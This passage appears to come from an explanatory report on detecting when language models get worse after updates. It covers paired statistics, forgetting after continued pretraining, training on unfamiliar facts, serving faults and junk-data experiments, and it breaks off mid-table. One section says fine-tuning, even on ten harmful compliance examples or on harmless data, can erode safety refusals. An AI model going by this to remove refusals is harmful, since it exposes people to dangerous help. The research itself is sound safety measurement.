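A test samples only some of the questions that someone might ask, so its result has a margin of error. Because both versions of the model answer the same questions, researchers can calculate that margin from the differences on individual questions. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, score each question as 1 if it is newly wrong, −1 if it is newly right and 0 if nothing changed. The average of these scores is the drop, and its paired standard error is

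SE = √{[F + BT − (F − BT)²]/N}

This formula uses the uncorrected F and BT. In the example, it gives a standard error of √(0.25/1000), or about 1.6 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the true drop probably lies between about 7 and 13 points. Treating the two scores as coming from different sets of questions would give a standard error of 1.9 points. The advantage of pairing grows as fewer answers change. Kübler and colleagues calculate that, for a typical compressed model with a score near 50% and 10% of answers changed, ignoring the pairing makes the standard error about 2.2 times too large.

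The test for a loss is a variant of a method that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It ignores every question that both versions of the system got right or both got wrong. If the update did no net harm, each changed answer is as likely to be newly right as newly wrong. Of 260 changed answers, about 130 should then be newly wrong, give or take 8. The example has 180 newly wrong answers, far too many to put down to chance.

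A drop of one point would be another matter. With the same number of changed answers, it would mean 135 newly wrong and 125 newly right, which is well within the range of chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference of a chosen size δ, which amounts to

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × V/δ²

where V is the variance of the difference on a single question. The two z values set the risk of a false alarm and the risk of missing a real drop. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection, the squared term is about 7.85. If 26% of answers change, V is about 0.26, and detecting a one-point drop takes about 20,400 questions. A test with 1,000 questions can reliably detect only drops of about 4.5 points or more.

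Detecting a drop takes fewer test questions if the update changes fewer answers. Kübler and colleagues detected a drop of 0.3 points in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model after reducing the precision of some of its calculations. They used 20,282 questions, and only about 4% of the answers changed.

Some answers change even if nobody has updated the model. Computers round numbers as they add them, so (a + b) + c may differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of the additions can depend on the hardware and on which other requests the computer is processing. When Kübler and colleagues reran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model or moved the same weights to different software or hardware, between 1.3% and 2.8% of its answers switched between right and wrong. They had set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, to zero. When they raised it to 0.3, about 20%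 of the answers switched on MMLU-Pro, the knowledge test that Lai and colleagues used. If half of those switches were from right to wrong and half from wrong to right, F and BT would each be about 10% for a model that had not changed.

A measurement of forgetting, F, needs a baseline. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. The forgetting measured after an update should clearly exceed the apparent forgetting between two such samples.

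Asking each question several times and averaging the scores also reduces the noise. In Miller's hypothetical 198-question test, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that combining pairing with averaging can reveal differences several times smaller than an ordinary comparison can. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores, because this changes the behaviour under test and can increase the variation between questions.

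Adding questions to a test reduces the standard error less when the questions come in related groups. A model that misreads a passage may miss all ten questions about it, so those questions are not independent tests. Miller found that the standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, was about three times larger once he allowed for this grouping. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites work by Messing which found that the standard errors from typical language-model evaluations were 40 to 60% too small.

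A test that finds no significant drop doesn't prove that the model is undamaged. For stronger evidence, researchers can use equivalence testing, in which they choose the largest loss they would tolerate and check whether the whole confidence interval stays within that limit. Suppose the limit is two points, and a 1,000-question test finds no drop at all but 26% of answers have changed. The usual 90% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 2.7 points to an equal gain, so the test can't rule out an unacceptable loss.

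Damage to one skill can also go undetected when results are pooled across benchmarks. Kübler and colleagues pool all the questions to look for broad losses, and use a separate "max drop" test to check whether the largest loss on any one benchmark is bigger than chance would produce, given the number of benchmarks. When they stored an 8-billion-parameter model's weights in 8 bits each, the pooled drop was only 0.11 points and could easily have been chance (p = 0.21), but the max drop test gave evidence of a loss on at least one benchmark (p = 0.014).

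To save time, they also suggest removing questions whose results rarely change. Almost half of the MMLU-Pro questions gave the same result in all ten noisy runs, and the remaining questions still captured most of the changes caused by compression. This shortcut seems riskier for measuring forgetting. Compression disturbs a model slightly, so it mostly affects answers that were already uncertain, while further training can destroy answers the model used to give reliably, as it did in Zheng and colleagues' experiment with invented people.

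### What does a sound experiment need?

To find out whether poor data made a model worse, researchers need a control model that goes through the same update with better data. Comparing the model before and after the update, however precisely, can't alone show what caused the difference, because training on almost any new text changes a model.

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, trained copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Twitter posts. The model's risk score on a test of harmful requests rose from 61.4 to 84.4 after training on posts that another language model had judged to be junk, and to 83.8 after training on posts judged to be high quality. Without the model trained on high-quality posts as a control, the researchers might have blamed the junk for the whole 23-point increase, but the difference in quality can account for at most 0.6 points.

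Measuring a loss still requires the original model's score. On a test of finding the most common words in a long text, the original model scored 91.8, a copy trained on a mixture with 80% junk scored 94.7, and the control model scored 96.8. The mixture improved the model, but by less than the control's better posts did. Comparing the copy only with the control would make this smaller gain look like damage. Xing and colleagues warn that their main measure has this limitation, because it compares the junk-trained models with the controls and not with the originals.

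The two updates should also match in everything except the feature under study. A larger dataset usually means more training steps, and more steps can cause more forgetting whatever the data contain. When Xing and colleagues sorted posts by popularity and length, they had only 1.22 million tokens for the control model, so they limited the junk to about the same amount. After training on the posts, they gave every copy the same instruction fine-tuning, and when they compared different mixtures, they fine-tuned the base model in the same way. Otherwise, the fine-tuning could have accounted for some of the differences.

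Xing and colleagues used mixtures with 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 100% junk data. If the damage grows steadily with the share of junk, it is less likely to be an accident of one training run. If it appears only at 100%, a small amount of good data may be enough to prevent it, which an experiment with only the two extremes could not show.

Repeated training runs are also necessary, because two copies trained on the same data can end up with different weights if the examples arrive in a different order. A test with many questions can show that one copy is worse than another, but not that the same dataset would produce a worse copy if the training were repeated. Harmon and colleagues varied the random seeds used for answering the questions, not those used for training.

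The tests must cover skills that the update did not target, because unintended losses occur there. Harmon and colleagues used nearly 100 sub-benchmarks, in areas from logic to culture, and found that losses were often concentrated in a few of them. A test on which the base model scores no better than chance cannot measure a loss, because its F_max is zero.

### What Hedges' g can show with four models

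To combine results from several models, Xing and colleagues used Hedges' g, a measure of how large a difference is relative to the usual spread of scores. For two groups with mean scores m₁ and m₂, it is

g = [1 − 3/(4(n₁ + n₂) − 9)] × (m₁ − m₂)/s

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of models in each group and s is the pooled standard deviation:

s = √{[(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²]/(n₁ + n₂ − 2)}

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations within each group. The factor in front corrects for small groups, which would otherwise tend to exaggerate the effect. With four models in each group, the factor is 0.87. By a common convention, a value of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Xing and colleagues describe effects above 0.3 as non-trivial.

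The same loss can give very different values of g, depending on which models researchers choose. Suppose four control models score 50, 60, 70 and 80, and training on junk instead lowers every score by 5 points. The pooled standard deviation is 12.9, so g is 0.34. If the control models had scored 58, 60, 62 and 64, the same 5-point loss would give a g of 1.7. The loss is equally consistent in both cases, but g is smaller in the first because the models' scores are more spread out.

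With four models, g is also very uncertain. When g is 0.3, the usual formula, which treats the two groups as independent, gives a standard error of about 0.62 and a 95% interval from about −0.9 to 1.5. That range includes both a large benefit and a very large harm. It overstates the uncertainty, because both groups started from the same four models and the comparison is therefore paired. Even so, if junk and control data were equally good, and each model had an even chance of doing worse after training on junk, all four would do worse in one of every 16 experiments on average.

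Xing and colleagues calculated 90% intervals by resampling their results 1,000 times, but resampling can't add new models to the four they tested. Two of the four were Qwen2.5 models, so they may react alike. A value of g from this design can show that an effect is large compared with the differences among these four models, but not that it would occur in others. Each model's scores, with paired standard errors, would be more informative.

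### Why perplexity can miss lost facts

Developers often monitor continued pretraining with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Lower values are better. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the average next-token loss that pretraining reduces. A perplexity of 12 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 12 tokens. Developers can calculate perplexity on any text without writing test questions.

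Most tokens in ordinary text carry no rare facts. Take a passage of 1,000 tokens in which 10 identify names that the model knew before an update. Suppose that after the update the average loss on those 10 rises from 1 to 5, so the probability of a typical name falls from about 37% to 0.7%. On the other 990 tokens, the loss improves slightly, from 2.50 to 2.45. The overall loss then falls from 2.485 to about 2.476, and perplexity improves from 12.0 to 11.9, even though the model has lost nearly all the names.

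Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Forgetting in Large Language Model Pre-Training*, found a similar pattern in practice. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, on about 13 billion tokens from a text collection called the Pile, then on about 49 billion from SlimPajama, a collection similar in style. As the model trained on SlimPajama, its perplexity on the Pile kept falling, with barely a sign of forgetting when the data changed. The share of tokens it predicted correctly dipped slightly at the change and then rose.

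Liao and colleagues tested for lost facts using names and other entities that were common in the Pile but rarer in SlimPajama. In one test, they gave the model the 32 tokens before an entity and checked whether the entity appeared in the next 32 tokens it wrote. In another, they ended the prompt with the entity and counted how many of the next 32 tokens matched the original text. Scores on both tests fell sharply after the switch to SlimPajama and were slow to recover. Perplexity on the same passages recovered more easily, apparently because a passage about a rare entity still consists mostly of common words.

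These tests probably exaggerate the loss of knowledge, because a model may know a fact and still continue the passage in different words, and because Liao and colleagues deliberately picked entities that the new data would rarely refresh. They also ran this experiment only on a small model. Still, the result shows that falling perplexity on old data is poor evidence that a model still knows old facts. Direct questions about rare facts, scored individually before and after the update, are a better check.

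### Finding the cause in a deployed system

Users who notice that an AI system has got worse usually can't see why. The weights or the context may have changed, but a fault in the software or hardware that runs the model can also spoil its answers, even if the model has lost nothing. Engineers can separate the possible causes by changing one part of the system at a time:

| Cause | What has changed | What restores good answers |
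|---|---|---|
| Learned damage | The weights | Going back to the earlier weights |
| Serving fault | The software or hardware running the model | Running the same weights on a working system |
| Changed prompt or memory | The context | Going back to the earlier context |
| Input drift | The questions users ask | Nothing needs restoring for old questions, which the model still answers well |

Kübler and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model whose weights had been compressed to 4 bits each. Its average score was 17.7%, compared with 57.2% for the original. When they spot-checked the same compressed weights in different software, the loss was much smaller, so they concluded that the first program, vLLM, probably had a bug. They compared the two programs on only some of the questions, so it is uncertain how much of the drop was caused by the bug rather than by compression.

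People outside the company that runs a model can rarely make such comparisons. In July 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* that GPT-4 had become much worse at some tasks between March and June. Its accuracy at judging whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan objected that every number in the test was prime. A model that switched from usually answering yes to usually answering no would have shown the same drop, even if it could distinguish primes from other numbers as well as before.

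The researchers then added numbers that were not prime to the test. Accuracy still fell between the two versions, from 84% to 51%, which is about what guessing would achieve. The decline on this task was real but much smaller than the first test suggested. It also didn't prove that the model had lost the skill, because the June version was less likely to work through the problem step by step when asked. The same study found that far less of GPT-4's code would run as written. But the June version often wrapped its code in formatting marks, which the researchers didn't remove, and they didn't check whether the code was correct. Outsiders could not inspect the weights or run the two versions under identical conditions, so they could show that behaviour had changed but not why.

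When users complained about Claude models in August and early September 2025, Anthropic could examine its own systems, and its published postmortem blamed three faults in how the models were served. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer contexts. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third interfered with the selection of the next token. The faults did not come from anything the models had learned, and engineers fixed them without retraining.

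Anthropic's regular evaluations had missed the problems, partly because the problems affected only some requests. In the worst hour, the routing fault affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If the affected answers had scored 10 points lower, the average would have dropped by only 1.6 points, which a test with 1,000 questions could easily have missed. Recording which server handled each answer makes such a fault easier to find, because engineers can compare scores between servers and see the 10-point difference.

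The same approach works for changes in the prompt. If a company updates its model's weights and its standing instructions on the same day, it can test the old and new weights with both the old and new instructions. A loss that appears with the new weights under both prompts points to the weight update, while a loss that appears with the new prompt under both sets of weights points to the instructions. If only the combination of new weights and new prompt scores badly, restoring either one will bring the score back, so a successful rollback of the weights does not by itself prove that the model forgot anything.

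All these checks need a fixed set of questions with known answers that engineers can reuse whenever they suspect a problem, because live traffic seldom comes with correct answers. If a classifier that adapts as it runs suddenly concentrates its predictions on a few labels, it may have lost competence, or its inputs may have become less varied. Running a saved copy of the old weights on the same inputs helps to tell the two apart.

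## Does sound but unfamiliar material erode what a model already knows?

### Updating a model with recent web pages

Developers can make an out-of-date language model more current by continuing its pretraining on recent web pages. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects older knowledge. They trained six open models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on about 6 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages filtered for educational value. They used only pages crawled after each model's knowledge cutoff, the date its original training data ended.

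Öncel and colleagues tested the six models on Daily Oracle, a set of true/false and multiple-choice questions generated from news articles between 2020 and mid-2025. Five of the models improved on questions about events after their cutoff, and five improved on questions about earlier events. The average gains were 0.043 and 0.027, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to each possible answer. For one of the five, Llama 3.1 8B, the gain on older questions rounds to zero. When they repeated the training for two of the models, scores on older questions changed by no more than 0.003, so most of the other gains are too large to be random variation between training runs.

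These results come from the learning rate that worked best for each model. When trained on the same pages at a higher rate, the smallest Llama model fell from 0.60 to 0.47 on older true/false questions, so good material alone did not prevent the loss.

Across thirteen benchmarks of general skills, every model's average score stayed within 0.01 of the base model's, and the 90% confidence interval for the change ran from −0.001 to +0.007. This is strong evidence against a broad decline, but it doesn't rule out losses on particular skills. OLMo 2 7B fell from 0.64 to 0.58 on a test of common sense and from 0.92 to 0.88 on basic arithmetic. It rose from 0.79 to 0.84 on yes/no questions about short passages, and its average stayed at 0.73.

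Individual answers changed much more than the averages. Llama 3.1 8B switched from right to wrong on 8.5% of the older true/false questions and from wrong to right on 8.2%. Across the six models, the share that switched from right to wrong ranged from 8.5% to 13.1%. Öncel and colleagues also found, across many training settings, that every 10 extra answers gained came with about 6 lost.

These figures are not corrected for guessing, which matters a lot when there are only two options. Llama 3.1 8B answered 74% of the older true/false questions correctly before the update. If it guesses whenever it doesn't know, it got about 26% of the questions right by luck. Guessing again on those would make half of them, or 13% of all the questions, newly wrong even if the model had forgotten nothing. The 8.5% could therefore be entirely changed guesses. But it could also include real losses, because a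 model whose weights have moved only slightly will probably repeat many of its guesses.

### Pages the model had seen before

Öncel and colleagues attribute the good scores on older questions mainly to repetition. FineWeb's makers removed duplicates within each web crawl but not between crawls. Only about 30–40% of the web addresses in the crawls used for the updates were new. The crawler had visited the rest before, although some of their content had changed. Many old pages therefore reappeared in the new data and acted as replay.

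If this explanation is right, the result gives little reason to think that data without such overlap is safe, such as a hospital's records or books in a language missing from the original training data. This material would rarely repeat what the model had already learned. The small model that Liao and colleagues trained on one text collection and then another forgot names that the second collection rarely mentioned, as the explanation would predict.

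Öncel and colleagues did not test the explanation by removing the revisited pages. They argue that a completely separate dataset isn't feasible, because most developers keep their training data secret and removing duplicates across crawls lowers the quality of what remains. But OLMo 2's training data are public, so someone could remove the pages the model had already seen, repeat the update, and check whether its older knowledge suffers.

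One of their results suggests that repetition may not be the whole explanation. They wrote extra questions from pages published after the last training crawl, so no training page could have reported the events. Five of the six models still improved, by 0.028 on average, almost exactly the gain on older questions. The updated models may have become better at answering news questions in general, or learned background that made the right answers easier to guess. Either change could also raise the score on older questions and hide some loss of older facts.

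Repeated updates did not erode earlier knowledge much more than a single update did. Öncel and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on data from three consecutive six-month periods in turn. Its score on questions from before the cutoff went from 0.536 to 0.552 after the first round, 0.550 after the second and 0.535 after the third. The final score was close to both the starting score and the score after a single update on all the data (0.538). Three rounds are too few to show whether the drop after the third would continue, and each round again contained many revisited pages.

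### Models specialised in code or mathematics

Developers also use continued pretraining to turn a general model into a specialist, in which case the new data differ much more from the old. Harmon and colleagues examined nearly 30 combinations of model and training method, mostly by comparing published models with the models their developers started from. After subtracting an estimate of lucky guesses, they call forgetting low if it affects less than 10% of test questions and moderate if it affects between 10% and 20%.

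Four Qwen2.5 models specialised in code, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, had forgotten between 6.4% and 8.0% and gained between 4.2% and 6.2%, so the net loss was small. A 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics had forgotten 12.9% and gained 6.3%. Its worst losses were in the liberal arts, where its answers to 20% of the questions changed from right to wrong. But it also lost more than it gained on multiple-choice mathematics (7.5% against 4.3%). Extensive training in mathematics is unlikely to have made the model worse at mathematics, so some of the measured loss probably comes from how it answered the test.

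Harmon and colleagues conclude that larger models forget less. This pattern is weak among the code specialists, where forgetting rose from 6.8% at 3 billion parameters to 8.0% at 14 billion, then fell to 6.4% at 32 billion. It is clearer in the next training stage, when the developers taught the same four models to follow instructions. Forgetting then fell steadily with size, from 13.0% to 8.4%.

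The specialists were also worse at following instructions. A code model might answer a question about a US president and then carry on writing code. Models trained further on programming problems sometimes answered a multiple-choice question with a number from the options instead of the requested letter. These models may have kept their knowledge, but they were still less useful to anyone who needs answers in a set format.

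The range of the training data mattered more than its amount. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on mathematics problems forgot 28.8% of the questions, more than half of what it had known. Three OpenThinker models, trained on a wider mixture, forgot between 2.9% and 12.6%. Harmon and colleagues found no consistent difference between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But the published models they compared also differed in size, data and starting point, so their comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments in which Shenfeld, Chen and their colleagues trained the same models both ways.

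The size of the change in a model's weights was a poor predictor of how much it forgot. Measured as vector lengths, the total change was 87% as large as the original weights for the 7-billion-parameter code model and 1.8% for the first OpenThinker model. Yet the code model forgot 7.6% of the questions, while the OpenThinker model forgot 12.6%.

### Why did earlier studies find more forgetting?

Harmon and colleagues list ten earlier studies of forgetting in language models and class the forgetting as high in seven. They attribute the difference to a gap between how continual-learning researchers set up experiments and how developers train models in practice.

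A typical continual-learning experiment trains a model on separate tasks in sequence and removes each task's data before the next begins. Nothing corrects the model when it drifts away from an old skill, just as nothing protected the first weight in the two-weight network. Developers often train instead on a broad mixture that revisits many old skills. The difference between the mathematics-only Llama model and the OpenThinker models fits this account, although those models also differed in other ways.

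Testing methods can also make the loss look larger than it is. The code specialists appeared to have lost a lot of knowledge when tested with chat-style prompts that had no worked examples.

Published models are also a favourable sample, because a company that ruins a model's general abilities in training will usually notice and try again, and outside researchers never see the failed version. The low figures therefore reflect what competent developers can achieve, and a developer who trains on unfamiliar data with less care may do worse.

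### Facts the model does not know

New pages and new specialisms mix familiar and unfamiliar material, so a more direct test is to teach a model true facts it doesn't know and then ask it about facts it already knew. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) did this with PaLM 2-S, a Google language model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (a hallucination is a plausible but false answer).

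The researchers first estimated what the model knew. They asked it each question using ten different prompts, and for each prompt they collected the model's most likely answer and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. If none of the 170 answers was correct, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on question-and-answer sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

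The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. After five to ten passes through the data, when its accuracy on separate questions was highest, it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown facts from the training data made almost no difference to accuracy at that point. Accuracy fell later, as training continued and the model learned the unknown facts too.

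Gekhman and colleagues summarised the effect in an equation:

Accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (N_known/N) − 8.3 × (N_unknown/N)

Accuracy is the percentage of correct answers on separate test questions, N is the number of training examples, and N_known and N_unknown are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far. The equation accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy. If half the training facts are unknown, learning all of them should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 percentage points. Accuracy actually fell from 43.0% at its best point to 38.8% at the end of training.

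The most telling results come from models trained on facts of a single kind and tested on other facts that the original model had always answered correctly:

| How often the original model got the training facts right | Accuracy on well-known facts at the best stopping point | Accuracy after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Sometimes | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Only when its answers were partly random | 95.0% | 73.5% |
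| Never | 95.6% | 55.8% |

The less the model knew about the training facts, the more accuracy it lost on facts it had known well. Long training alone can't explain the loss, because fifty passes over known facts did almost no harm. Nor can poor quality, since all the training answers were taken from the same database and meant to be true. This is good evidence that unfamiliar facts can do damage just by being unfamiliar, at least when a developer trains a model on little else for a long time.

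The damage extended to other kinds of question. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming the founders of organisations. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learns a general habit of giving answers that its knowledge doesn't support. When they replaced the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know", accuracy on the questions the model answered was 61.8% and did not fall with further training. The model made fewer false statements, but it answered only 58.7% of the questions at the best stopping point. It therefore answered about 36% of all the questions correctly, compared with 43% for the model trained on the real answers.

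Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model because of the cost. The developers of Llama 3 say they used such findings when choosing instruction-tuning examples, and tried to keep the examples consistent with what the model already knew.

### What a model learns from questions it cannot answer

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, investigated where the false answers come from. During fine-tuning, a model that can't work out the answer to a question can still reduce its loss by learning which answers are common for that type of question. Kang and colleagues call such an answer a "blind guess" and propose that the model gives one whenever it is later asked an unfamiliar question.

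In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with options A to D. In one version of the training data, the correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over the four options, but the answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. The model trained on this data did well on familiar test questions, but as the questions became less familiar, its answers moved towards an even split between B and C. When the correct answers to both familiar and unfamiliar training questions were spread evenly, the model's answers moved towards an even split over all four options instead.

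The same thing happened with reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues gave a model 2 points for a correct answer and took away 3 for a wrong one, so a blind guess among four options scored 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when declining to answer also lost 3 points, which made guessing the better choice, and it declined when there was no penalty for doing so.

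These experiments explain how a model behaves when it never knew the answer, which isn't a loss of competence. PaLM 2-S fell from 95.6% to 55.8%, so it must also have started to treat questions it could answer as if it couldn't. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence of how that happens.

Dang and colleagues invented people with four attributes each (birth year, death year, university and subject of study). They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model about some of these people, then fine-tuned it on questions. For one attribute, such as the university, all the fine-tuning questions were about people the model had not been taught about. Its accuracy on that attribute for the people it had been taught about fell by more than half. It also got worse on the other attributes and on real-world questions. They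 repeated their main experiments on Qwen and Llama models with up to 32 billion parameters.

Their results change the practical lesson from PaLM 2-S, because the total share of unknown facts predicted the damage poorly. A small number of unknown facts did severe harm when the training data contained no known facts of the same type, and much less harm when it contained some. Leaving out the known facts also gave the model less practice with that type of question, which may explain part of the difference.

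Dang and colleagues also measured attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the words in its context when producing the next one. After training on unknown people, the model gave less weight to the person's name just before stating the fact. This makes sense, because an unfamiliar name doesn't help the model find the answer. But a model that gives names less weight will also do worse on people it has already learned about. When Dang and colleagues added a few known facts near the end of training, attention to names and accuracy both recovered. The link between the two is still a correlation, because the known facts may also have changed other things in the model.

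### When a new fact turns up in the wrong place

A single new text can also affect unrelated answers. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained language models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time, each mixed into ordinary training data for 20 to 40 steps. One text associated the feeling of joy with the colour vermilion. Afterwards, the model's output described polluted water as often muddy brown but possibly vermilion, and it applied the word to sand and human skin too.

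Sun and colleagues call this effect priming, after a similar effect in psychology. They measured it with the ratio

S = average of [P_after(keyword | prompt) / P_before(keyword | prompt)]

taken over prompts on the same theme, such as colours. P is the probability that the model gives to the keyword as the next word. A large ratio need not mean many wrong answers. If the probability of "vermilion" rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, S is 1,000, but the word will still rarely appear.

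The best predictor of priming was how surprising the keyword had been before training. Priming was common when the model had given the keyword a probability below about one in a thousand in its original text, and there was little priming above that level. The pattern appeared in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. The effect was much weaker on prompts about other themes, such as jobs or countries.

Many of the texts were false or nonsensical, so this experiment doesn't show the effect of sound material alone, but it suggests that a true fact could spread in the same way if it were surprising enough to the model. In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), a model trained on a false claim that mammals appeared 79 million years ago also used 79 for their running speed and the distance they travelled. Ordinary facts had much less of this effect, as expected, but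 so did randomly jumbled ones, which should have been at least as surprising. A text may therefore need to be coherent as well as surprising to spread.

Experiments from 2026 suggest that damage from training on new facts is often less permanent than it looks. Palit and colleagues could undo most of the loss in their models, and they traced the early loss to a shared shift towards the new answers. That shift resembles priming on a larger scale and may explain how PaLM 2-S lost so many well-known facts without training on anything that contradicted them.

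The results from Öncel and colleagues also show that the danger is limited. The recent web pages in their study must have contained many facts that were new to the models, yet average scores on older questions held steady or rose in most models. Those facts were scattered through ordinary prose with familiar material, and most of the models trained on the pages only once. The fine-tuned models that lost the most had trained for dozens of passes on bare questions and answers, nearly all of them unfamiliar. A developer who adds new facts in a broad mixture of text runs a much smaller risk than one who repeatedly trains a model on a list of them.

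### Do refusals go first?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help making a weapon. Researchers have found that fine-tuning on harmless data, such as ordinary instructions with helpful answers, can weaken these refusals, even if the data never mentions a dangerous subject.

Refusals may be easier to lose than skills. A model learns grammar, arithmetic and general knowledge throughout pretraining, but it usually learns to refuse in a short final stage. Zheng and colleagues removed a model's refusals with just ten harmful examples of compliance. Harmless instruction data also reward the model for complying every time, so they may weaken refusals too, only more slowly.

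The experiment by Xing and colleagues gives some support to this order of events, because safe behaviour declined while at least one skill improved. Even training on the high-quality Twitter posts, followed by ordinary instruction tuning, made their Llama model much riskier on harmful requests. Yet a control model in the same study got better at finding common words in long texts.

Most of the other evidence can't settle the question. Harmon and colleagues include a category called safety, but it consists of multiple-choice questions about ethics, truthfulness and risk. A model can answer these correctly and still help with a harmful request. Öncel and colleagues updated base models, which had not yet been trained to refuse such requests. To test the question directly, researchers would need to fine-tune a chat model on harmless data, save copies along the way, and test each copy on both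 harmful requests and its core task. If refusals reliably weakened before performance on the core task declined, a developer who tested only the core task would release a less safe model without noticing.

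## Does low-quality text damage a language model?

The "brain rot" experiment by Xing and colleagues is the best-known evidence that low-quality text can damage a language model. "Brain rot" is a popular name for the dulling effect that trivial online content supposedly has on people. The researchers proposed that continued pretraining on junk web text does lasting harm to a model's abilities, and they tested this on Twitter posts. The 2026 Conference on Language Modeling accepted their paper, according to Texas A&M Stories' *AI models can get brain rot, too* (2026). However, other researchers have mixed large amounts of junk into a model's pretraining data from the start and found little harm, or even a benefit.

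### Two definitions of junk

Xing and colleagues defined junk posts in two ways. Under their engagement definition, junk posts have fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets and replies. The control posts have more than 100 tokens and no more than 500 such reactions. For their semantic definition, they had the language model GPT-4o mini sort posts by content. Its instructions listed conspiracy theories, clickbait, spam and boastful lifestyle posts as junk, and accurate, thoughtful or educational posts as high quality. Three researchers labelled a sample by the same rules to check the model's labels.

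Each copy of the four models was trained on its 1.22 million tokens of posts three times before the instruction fine-tuning. One of the main tests was ARC-Challenge, a set of 1,172 hard school science questions, which the models answered with step-by-step reasoning. Another was RULER, which tests whether a model can find and combine details in a long artificial text, here 4,096 tokens.

These are the scores for Llama 3 8B:

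| Share of junk | Reasoning, engagement definition | Reasoning, semantic definition | Long texts, engagement definition | Long texts, semantic definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.2 | 77.2 | 93.9 | 93.9 |
| 0% (control) | 72.1 | 76.6 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 77.6 | 89.7 | 93.4 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 77.3 | 80.0 | 93.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 77.6 | 79.0 | 92.9 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 67.7 | 71.0 | 86.2 |

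Both scores fell as the share of engagement junk rose. Nearly all the damage from semantic junk came between 80% and 100% junk, so making one fifth of the posts good was enough to keep the reasoning score at the level of the control. The control posts for the engagement definition also did some harm. The copy trained on them lost 5.1 points on reasoning, compared with 20 for the all-junk copy, so the difference between the posts could explain 14.9 of those 20 points.

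The other three models suffered less on reasoning:

| Model and test | Original | Engagement control | Engagement junk | Semantic control | Semantic junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, reasoning | 88.1 | 88.0 | 83.5 | 88.6 | 86.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, long texts | 93.3 | 92.9 | 88.6 | 93.6 | 92.5 |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning | 89.9 | 90.3 | 86.4 | 90.4 | 89.7 |
| Qwen3 4B, long texts | 95.0 | 94.1 | 93.3 | 95.4 | 95.3 |
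| Qwen2.5 0.5B, reasoning | 43.3 | 38.1 | 31.4 | 41.3 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, long texts | 76.8 | 67.8 | 47.6 | 74.4 | 71.3 |

The copy trained on junk scored below its control in every comparison, which would be unlikely if the two kinds of posts were equally good. But only the semantic definition measures quality, and under that definition models other than Llama lost at most 3.1 points. Some of the smallest differences could be due to chance. If a tenth of the answers on ARC-Challenge differ between two copies, the standard error of the difference is about 0.9 points.

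Some scores also do not fall steadily as the share of junk rises. On the easier ARC questions, without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3 4B scored 75.0 after training on the engagement control posts, 77.2 after a mixture with 80% junk, and 51.7 after pure junk.

Xing and colleagues also trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on engagement junk, and its score on ARC-Challenge without reasoning fell from 57.8 to 52.7. They report no control for this model, so the extra training rather than the junk could have caused the drop. The 8-billion-parameter model lost 5.9 points on the same test, and its control lost 1.3.

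### Was poor quality the cause?

Xing and colleagues also trained copies of Llama 3 8B on a random sample of Twitter posts and on C4, a filtered collection of ordinary web pages, using the same amounts of data and the same training procedure. These comparisons make it easier to see how much of the damage came from junk. The risk score in the last column comes from AdvBench, a test of harmful requests, and higher scores are worse.

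| Training text | Reasoning | Long texts | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Engagement control posts | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
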